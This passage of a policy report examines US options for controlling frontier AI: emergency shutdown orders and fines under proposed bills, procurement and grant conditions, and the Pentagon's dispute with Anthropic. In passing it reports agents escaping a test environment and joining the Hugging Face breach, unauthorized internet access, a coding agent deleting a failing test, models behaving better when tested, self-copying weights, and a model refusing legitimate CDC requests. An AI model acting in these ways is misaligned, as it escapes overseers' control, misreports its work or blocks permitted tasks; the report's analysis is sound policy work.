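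| Maximum daily fine for defiance | $10 million | $20 million | Draft not public |

Charlie Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. A judge would better protect developers from a biased official. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so the delay might be short. The bigger difficulty is that a judge with no technical staff would have to weigh Commerce's evidence against that of a company that knows its model far better.

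### Would these powers have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu and Moran cite the breach as an example of the danger their bill addresses. But the posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The timing helps explain why the bill is poorly suited to the breach.

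The bill has an exception for tests, but it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so Homeland Security could argue that the exception stopped applying when the agents broke out. OpenAI could reply that the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't limit to controlled environments.

The coverage rules, which require outside customers and large revenue in the previous year, are a bigger obstacle. The research model behind most of the breach had no customers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was too new to have earned anything in 2025. The bill would therefore not cover the breach unless officials treated all of OpenAI's models as one system.

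The same bill may cover too much when applied to models in ordinary use. Its definition of loss of control includes a model pursuing any goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make a program appear to work arguably meets that definition. Any order would have to be proportionate, but officials could usually find an incident to justify one.

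The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no exception for testing, and the Act covers models that a company never sells. The Secretary would still have to find a catastrophic risk, and the theft of limited private data and credentials falls far short of one. But many companies install models from Hugging Face, and an agent that tampered with popular ones could do much more damage. The Secretary could reasonably have required better isolation before similar tests continued, though OpenAI would have had a fair argument that a finding of catastrophic risk was speculative.

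Anthropic's draft uses a similar level of harm, but a judge would probably want more evidence that such harm was close. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading labs has caused over $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

### Is the fine large enough?

The maximum fine for defying an order is $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act and $20 million a day under the Kill Switch Act. For a company with annualized revenue of $65 billion, or about $178 million a day, those fines are less than 6% and about 11% of daily revenue.

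Whether such a fine deters a company depends on how much it would lose by obeying. If s is the share of revenue that comes from the stopped model and m is the profit margin on that revenue, the fine exceeds the lost profit only when

F > s × m × R

where F is the daily fine and R is daily revenue. With a margin of 50%, the $10 million fine is too small once the model brings in more than about 11% of revenue. The $20 million fine is too small above about 22%. A flagship model could easily bring in more than either.

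A fixed fine is also harsh on smaller companies. A developer that only just qualifies as large under the FRONTIER Act has revenue of about $46,000 a day, so one day's fine could exceed 200 days' revenue. A maximum based on revenue would work better for both the largest and smallest developers covered.

Prison is a stronger deterrent than fines for the people who decide whether to comply. Anyone who willfully violated a FRONTIER Act order, or directed someone else to, could face up to 10 years in prison. A court would also have to order compliance once the Attorney General showed a violation. The Kill Switch Act has no criminal penalty of its own, so it relies more on fines and civil lawsuits.

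Two bills would also let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. They are Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. Damages rise with the harm, and victims can sue even if the government does nothing. But lawsuits take years, and a company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets. Liability is therefore a better deterrent to breaches like the one at Hugging Face than to the disasters that emergency orders are meant to prevent.

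### What can an order not do?

An order cannot recall open weights. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the model and ran it alone. It would normally cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the original's output, but officials could enforce this only against people who were bound by the order and could be found. The same problem arises if an AI agent copies its own weights to someone else's computer, because the developer can switch off only the machines it controls.

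Officials also need to know whose model is responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI did not publicly identify its models' involvement until July 21. Unless OpenAI had told them privately, officials could not have named the developer and model in an order during those five days. Fast incident reporting would shorten such a delay, but only once the developer knew what had happened.

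The US government mostly cannot enforce an order or a fine against foreign developers with no US staff or assets, though the Kill Switch Act could cover a US company that hosts their models.

Emergency powers also don't cover problems found before an emergency. A very large developer would have 14 days to tell its IVO, the licensed private verifier it hires, how it planned to fix a problem, but the House text does not clearly require it to make the fix. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants officials to have tools to close such gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. A power to order a specific correction, with a deadline and a chance to object, would be less drastic than a shutdown and probably more useful.

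### When regulators ground an aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long had the power to ground an aircraft model. In January 2013 it grounded Boeing's 787 after a battery fire on a parked plane and a battery failure on another in flight, although nobody had died. The planes returned to service about three months later, after Boeing redesigned the battery system.

The FAA was slower with the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, in October 2018, it reminded pilots how to respond to the fault but let the planes keep flying. That December, it estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, as a congressional inquiry later revealed. After the second crash, on March 10, 2019, China grounded the plane the next day and European regulators the day after that. The FAA followed on March 13 and kept the plane grounded for 20 months.

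The 737 MAX case shows that a regulator can delay even when it has the power to act, a crash to investigate and an alarming forecast. The Commerce Department would usually have weaker evidence and face a company just as important to the economy. The 787 case is more encouraging because the regulator grounded the aircraft after two similar failures, although no one had died. Congress could set a similar threshold by requiring the Secretary to consider an order, and explain any refusal, whenever a developer's models escape their test environment twice within a year.

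Grounding airliners is easier to enforce than shutting down an AI model, because every airliner has a registration number and needs a runway, while a copied model needs only suitable computers. An airline can often move passengers to another type of plane, but a business that has built its software around one model may have no quick replacement.

### Could a president misuse the power?

A government can also use the power to switch off a company's main product to punish the company. In February and March 2026 the Trump administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing business with it. Judge Rita Lin paused the government's ban and found no "legitimate basis" for the claim that Anthropic might become a saboteur, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on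 AI Tool*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington declined in April to pause the Pentagon's separate designation. After the government submitted its justification, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the record as "slim".

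In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said the June export-control letter gave no specific details of the security problem. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the company understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards on hacking, and it called the issue narrow. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government may have had classified evidence. Without a published reason, outsiders could not tell which side was right.

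The FRONTIER Act would require much more explanation. It would also make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an order that bypassed the section.

But an official could avoid the section by giving a different reason for the order. If Commerce said that a model posed an ordinary security risk rather than a catastrophic one, it could still try to use export controls, and fewer of the new safeguards would apply even though the stated danger was smaller. Congress could prevent this by requiring that any order restricting a model because of its dangerous capabilities be issued under the section, with narrow exceptions for exports and the government's own use.

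Other safeguards are weaker than they look. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment for a final order only "if the Secretary has published methods" for judging the risk, so the Secretary could avoid the assessment by not publishing any. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice. A court could not review the evidence for a provisional order during a 45-day period, more than twice as long as the 19 days Anthropic's models were offline in June.

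A president could also protect a favored company by doing nothing. Under both House bills, the Secretary "may" issue an order but does not have to explain a refusal. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could ask to see an IVO's warnings, but they could not use Section 8 to stop the model. Congress should receive those warnings too, along with the Secretary's reasons for rejecting any.

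Congress could combine the FRONTIER Act's speed with the judicial check in Anthropic's draft. Commerce could order a model offline immediately but would need a judge's approval within, say, seven days to keep it offline. Similarly, federal courts can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires after 14 days.

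## What can the government achieve as a buyer and a funder?

The government can issue an emergency order only when there is a grave danger and, in most cases, only under a new law. As a buyer or funder, it can instead make safety measures a condition of the deal, though a company can decline.

### How does a purchasing rule reach a model?

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, has issued a series of memoranda telling federal agencies what to ask for when they buy AI. An agency's contracting officer turns those instructions into contract clauses. The agency often signs with a cloud provider or reseller, so the contract has to require that company to pass the clauses on to the developer. The Pentagon got Anthropic's Claude models through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

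A security official must then approve the system. For cloud services, the approval usually builds on FedRAMP, a program in which an outside assessor checks a provider's security and agencies share the result. If the company breaks the contract, the agency can withhold payment or cancel the contract. In serious cases, the government can bar the company from federal work for years. A company that knowingly lies to get paid can owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act.

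These steps help only if agencies follow them. The Agriculture Department's inspector general found that 73 of the department's 82 known AI uses had no authorization to operate, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.

### What do the rules require now?

OMB's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, governs how agencies use AI. It is strictest for "high-impact" uses, where a system's output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The agency must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and make sure people can step in. The tests concern the agency's own use, so a veterans' hospital would check whether a model misses tumors, but not whether it can help someone make a virus.

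A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchases. Agencies must secure the right to test and monitor a system during the contract, and vendors must give notice before adding new AI features. Vendors may not train publicly available models on nonpublic government data without consent. Both memoranda exempt national security systems.

M-26-04, an OMB memorandum from December 2025, carries out an order by President Trump against what he called "woke AI". Contracts for language models must require truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Agencies must obtain the developer's usage policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask how the developer trained and evaluated the model. The memorandum does not require tests of dangerous capabilities, but it shows that OMB can, without a new statute, obtain documents from every developer that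 sells to the government.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, proposed an AI clause of its own. The draft would have required vendors to disclose the AI systems they used and report security incidents within 72 hours. It would also have given the government the right to use a model for any lawful purpose, and barred the model from refusing requests because of the vendor's policies. After companies objected, GSA left the clause out of that spring's contract update.

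| Rule | Testing | Disclosure | Incident notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 and M-25-22, in force | Agency tests its own high-impact uses | New AI features | None specific to model behavior |
| M-26-04, in force | Agency may ask for the developer's results | Usage policy, model card, user guidance | Channel for reporting bad answers |
| GSA clause, proposed March 2026 | Government may run its own tests | AI systems used in the work | 72 hours for security incidents |
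| FedRAMP, in force | Outside assessment of cloud security | Security documents | One hour for security incidents |
| Defense rules, in force | Security tests and evaluation of each new model | Varies by contract | 72 hours for cyber incidents affecting defense information |
| S. 5601, in Senate committee | None | Security practices, access to weights, past misbehavior | 72 hours or seven days |

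The Pentagon's testing is the most thorough in the table. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that whenever the department wants to deploy a new Claude model, it and outside cloud providers give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The tests can reveal poor performance or hidden biases, but a model that recognizes a test could still behave better during it than in actual use.

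The notice periods are short because the rules are about computer security. If someone steals files from a provider's cloud, the provider must tell its customers within an hour. But if a model deceives its developer during a test and no government data is affected, these rules probably don't require anyone to tell the government.

### What would a safety clause add?

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (S. 5601) would close part of that gap for the Pentagon. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced it on September 29, 2026, and it went to the Armed Services Committee, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill would cover companies that hold or are bidding for at least $100 million in defense contracts for AI. The company must also have spent at least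 $1 billion on AI research in three years, or use a model from a company that did.

Contractors would report who has access to their model weights, how they vet staff, and any theft or sabotage. They would also report cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted on its own, as Vincent (2026) explains in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. They would have to report thefts of weights and similar incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours, and worrying behavior within seven days of discovering that it was material. Every 90 days they would certify that their information was still accurate and complete. A knowingly false certificate could lead to a claim for triple damages, so someone senior would have a strong reason to check it.

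OpenAI had a defense award of up to $200 million, so the bill would probably have covered the company, unless only money already paid counts toward the $100 million threshold. If OpenAI had recognized on May 26 that an agent's unauthorized internet access was material, it would have had to tell the Pentagon by June 2, more than a month before the Hugging Face breach. But the seven-day reporting period would not have started until someone at the company recognized that the access was material.

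The bill does not require any tests. A fuller safety clause could make the developer give CAISI the exact version that an agency will use, report incidents involving unreleased models, and keep an earlier version ready in case the new one fails. It could also require logs that neither an intruder nor an AI agent can rewrite, which investigators need. Bill Wright of the data storage company Everpure, which would profit from such a rule, told MeriTalk that auditors need records of what a model did once deployed, and that an attacker who can alter the logs can destroy the audit trail.

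### How much leverage does a contract give?

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and three other frontier developers got awards of the same size. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then around $4 billion, so the ceiling equaled about 5% of one year's revenue. A little over a year later, annualized revenue was $65 billion and the same ceiling equaled about 0.3%, or half that if spread over the two years. The government's leverage as a customer shrank more than tenfold in that time because other customers bought much more.

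Whether such a contract can buy a condition depends on how much the condition costs the company. At a profit margin of 50%, a contract worth $100 million a year earns $50 million in profit. Suppose a condition delays a new model that would raise the company's annual revenue of $65 billion by 10%. Each day of delay would cost about $18 million in revenue, or $9 million in profit. A year's profit from the contract would cover less than six days of delay, far short of a 30-day review. It could easily cover an audit, a set of test reports or an incident hotline, which might cost a few million dollars.

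Companies seem to want federal work for more than the revenue. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of access to their products for $1. An agency that builds its routines around one model may pay full price later, and a bank may trust a product that the military has approved. Classified work also gives a developer access to problems and expertise it cannot find elsewhere. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for its security clearance, which suggests that it valued the work highly.

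The government has more leverage over a developer through its other suppliers than through its own contract with the developer. Thousands of companies sell to the Pentagon, and many of them use AI in that work. If the government bars them from using a particular model, the model's developer loses their business too. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the government's measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". This is the company's own estimate, but the government did not rebut it. Even $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling of Anthropic's contract.

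Federal contract terms can also spread to buyers outside the federal government. Executive Order 14409 directs Homeland Security to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate (White House). A hospital with no AI experts may copy the terms federal agencies use.

This spread is less certain if a developer makes a separate product for the government. Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national security users, has different safeguards from the public version, so a rule about Claude Gov alone might not affect other users. A clause aimed at catastrophic risk should therefore cover how the developer tests and secures all its frontier models.

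### Does public purchasing change private practice?

The best evidence comes from buildings. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), the economists Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private standard for green construction. These rules did not bind private developers. Simcoe and Toffel compared how many private projects registered for LEED over time in these cities and in similar cities without such a rule.

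Private developers adopted the standard more in the cities with a purchasing rule, and more local architects, engineers and other professionals became accredited in LEED. The rule may not have caused this, because a city with environmentally minded voters might have both a green purchasing rule and green private developers anyway. Simcoe and Toffel therefore also looked at neighboring cities that had adopted no rule, and found more private LEED projects and expertise there too. That makes a causal effect more plausible, although neighboring cities can also share environmental attitudes.

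City governments put up only a small share of new buildings, so the effect probably came from the expertise that the rule created. Local firms that had learned the standard for a public library could apply it more cheaply to an office building. Something similar could happen with AI testing. If every federal contract for a frontier model required an outside assessment, more organizations would learn to do these assessments, and insurers or banks could then hire them.

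LEED already existed, though, with a checklist that any trained person could apply, and there is no equally settled standard for frontier-model safety. The owner of a LEED-certified building also gets lower energy bills and can advertise the certificate to tenants, while the main benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe goes to people outside the AI company. The study therefore gives more support for using government purchases to spread a good test than for using them to make companies accept a costly one.

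### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon used its position as a customer to press Anthropic to loosen its restrictions. Anthropic's policy for military users was already looser than its public one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, these limits existed only in writing, because Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

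In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Claude as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

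Both sides had a serious case. The Pentagon did not want a supplier to be able to veto lawful military decisions, and commanders cannot base plans on software that may refuse an order. Refusals can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Anthropic replied that its own testing showed Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that surveillance law predates tools that can analyze huge amounts of personal data. It also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

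A buyer who cannot agree on terms can go elsewhere. The administration went much further by imposing the government-wide ban and ordering defense contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later interpreted the measures more narrowly, saying that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

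The label rests on two laws, and courts have reached opposite results on them. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the label under the first law, which covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage a military system. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

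On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department thought the contract authorized. In his view the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat reported in *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law made a company a supply-chain risk for enforcing its limits in an "honest and upfront" way, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

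The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, while other agencies may still buy it. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta supports the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The administration opposed it on November 18, saying the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

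In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court could still let the ruling stand.

If it does, a developer that openly refuses one use of its model could lose all its defense business under a law meant to target saboteurs. Companies bidding for defense work would then have a reason to give up safeguards before anyone asks. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, signed agreements in May to put their models on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to Vincent. This is only weak evidence that the pressure worked, since some of them might never have wanted limits.

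Anthropic's refusal also shows that direct spending gives the government little influence over a company with strong views and many other customers. Anthropic gave up a contract worth up to $200 million and risked losing far more. A future administration that wanted stricter safeguards could meet the same resistance from a company that considered them too expensive.

### Refusing Chinese models

The China FIREWALL Act of 2026 (H.R. 10670) would ban Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. According to MeriTalk, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, introduced it on October 1, and it went to the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee. The Star reported in *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025) that Gottheimer and a Republican colleague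 had sought a narrower ban on the DeepSeek app in February 2025.

The ban on purchases could also affect products sold to private customers. Many US software companies build products on Chinese open models because the weights are free. A company that sells to both agencies and private customers would have to keep two versions or replace the model for everyone, and one version is usually cheaper. The ban could therefore reduce the use of models whose developers the US cannot fine.

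How much safety this ban adds depends on the danger. The DeepSeek app sends users' data to China, but a copy of the weights on an agency's own computers need not send data anywhere, so the remaining fear is a hidden flaw in the model. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican who wants a similar ban for government contractors, argued in a letter that Chinese models may contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances" (Semafor, *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*). He is right about the limits of audits, which also apply to American models.

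A ban would also be hard to enforce. A vendor might not know that a component from another firm started as a Chinese model, since further training can hide its origin. Agencies would have to rely on vendors' certificates and investigate the doubtful ones.

### Conditions on research grants

The best precedent for a safety condition on grants is the rules for recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists combine from different organisms. In 1975, scientists worried about accidental epidemics met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. The following year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned their ideas into guidelines for the researchers it funded. The guidelines sorted experiments by risk, required safer laboratories for the riskier ones and at first banned a few.

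NIH left most of the checking to the institutions. Each had to set up a biosafety committee to review experiments, and the committee must now include at least two outsiders. If an institution takes any NIH money for recombinant DNA research, all its work of this kind has to follow the guidelines, including work that private donors pay for. NIH can suspend or end the funding of those who break the rules. It used that power against Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval.

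NIH could also change the rules quickly. It relaxed them in stages, without waiting for Congress, as experiments turned out to be safer than many had feared. Nobody knows how many accidents the rules prevented, since the original fears may have been exaggerated. But within a few years they established a review system across American universities.

The NIH's rules for recombinant DNA research worked because biologists could hardly do without NIH money. Private companies did not need it, and bills to extend the rules to them failed in the late 1970s. Many complied voluntarily, and others had to under local laws, such as the one Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 1977.

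Frontier developers today resemble those companies. A developer that barely qualifies as large under the FRONTIER Act spends about $333 million a year on AI. The biggest AI Forge award, at $3 million, would be less than 1% of that. The developer would turn down the award if it came with an NIH-style rule covering everything the company does.

Grant conditions can still cover universities, for example when one of their laboratories plans to release the weights of a biology model. They can also reduce the damage a frontier model could do. Someone who follows a model's instructions for making a virus may need to order DNA from a supplier. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that institutions with federal research funding buy only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Suppliers that want university business would then have to screen. The condition would not stop a criminal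 from using a supplier that doesn't screen, so it works best alongside a rule that all suppliers must screen.

### Land, power, computing time and tax relief

AI developers need a lot of land and electricity, and the federal government controls some of both. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to offer sites for AI data centers. The conditions included security standards and an evaluation of the national-security risks of models developed there. President Trump revoked the order that July but kept the idea of using federal land, and the Energy Department chose four sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

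A lease of federal land for a data center gives the government more leverage than a small contract, because a company cannot easily move a finished data center. The government could require the tenant to protect model weights to a set standard and let CAISI test models trained on the site. But the company can refuse these conditions before it signs. Private land is plentiful, so a developer might accept them only if the federal site came with something scarce, such as faster permits or a ready grid connection.

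Electricity may be the scarcer resource. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, supplies power for xAI's data center in Memphis. Congress created the authority to sell electricity and develop the region, so attaching AI safety terms to its power supply would probably require a new law. Most data centers buy from private utilities under state regulation instead. The government can easily attach conditions to free computing time on its own machines, but this attracts mainly universities and small firms, because the largest developers have more computing of their own.

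Tax relief can be worth more to a company than a government award. Since 2025, a company that buys chips can deduct their whole cost from its taxable profit in the first year, instead of spreading the deduction over six tax years under the ordinary schedule. At a tax rate of 21%, deducting $10 billion of chips saves $2.1 billion either way, but the company gets the saving sooner. At an interest rate of 8%, that is worth about $260 million, more than the ceiling of the Pentagon's 2025 award.

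Congress could limit the faster deduction to developers that pass an independent safety audit. It set a similar condition in the 2022 climate law, which gives many clean-energy projects a tax credit five times as large if the builder meets rules on wages and apprenticeships. The Internal Revenue Service cannot judge an AI model, so the Commerce Department would have to certify compliance. The condition would have little effect on a developer with no taxable profit, and it would not reach one that rents its chips unless it also applied to the data center's owner.

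### Broadband money and state AI laws

Grant conditions, like contract terms, can strengthen or weaken safety rules. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money, as far as the law allows. That part is the roughly $21 billion left after building networks under a $42.45 billion program, which Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. The order also told agencies to consider similar conditions on other grants.

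A state might drop a frontier-safety law to keep the federal money, even if no court would have struck it down. The pressure is greatest on poor rural states. California's entire share of the program was about $1.9 billion, around 0.6% of one year's state budget.

### What are the legal limits?

Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), conditions on money for states must be clear and related to the purpose of the spending. The Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012 it ruled that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid money, which made up over 10% of an average state's budget. The broadband money is far too small for the 2012 ruling to help California. States have a better argument because Congress did not include AI laws when it wrote the program's conditions, and the president generally cannot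 add a condition that Congress never authorized.

Presidents set conditions on federal contracts under a 1949 law that lets them make policies for economical and efficient purchasing. President Biden used it in 2021 to require COVID-19 vaccination for contractors' employees, and several federal courts blocked the requirement as too remote from purchasing. A clause on the safety of the model an agency buys would be easier to defend in court than one on the developer's unreleased research models, although those models may pose the greatest danger. Congress could settle the legal question by passing a law such as S. 5601.

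Since 1994, Congress has also told agencies to buy commercial products on ordinary commercial terms where they can, so an unusual safety clause needs a basis in a statute, an order or a regulation. Agencies usually have to invite public comment before they adopt a purchasing rule that significantly affects contractors, and they cannot simply add new duties to contracts companies have already signed.

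The First Amendment protects contractors as well. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that a government generally may not end a contract to punish the contractor for speaking on public issues, and in 2013 that it may not use grants to control what recipients say outside the funded program. A duty to report test results for a purchased model would probably be allowed under these rulings, but a duty to endorse the government's view of AI risk would violate them. It also matters whether a penalty is tied to a contract. At a hearing in Anthropic's case, a Justice Department lawyer would not say categorically whether the usual test for contractors' speech could cover a ban on all commercial dealings with the company, according to Lawfare.
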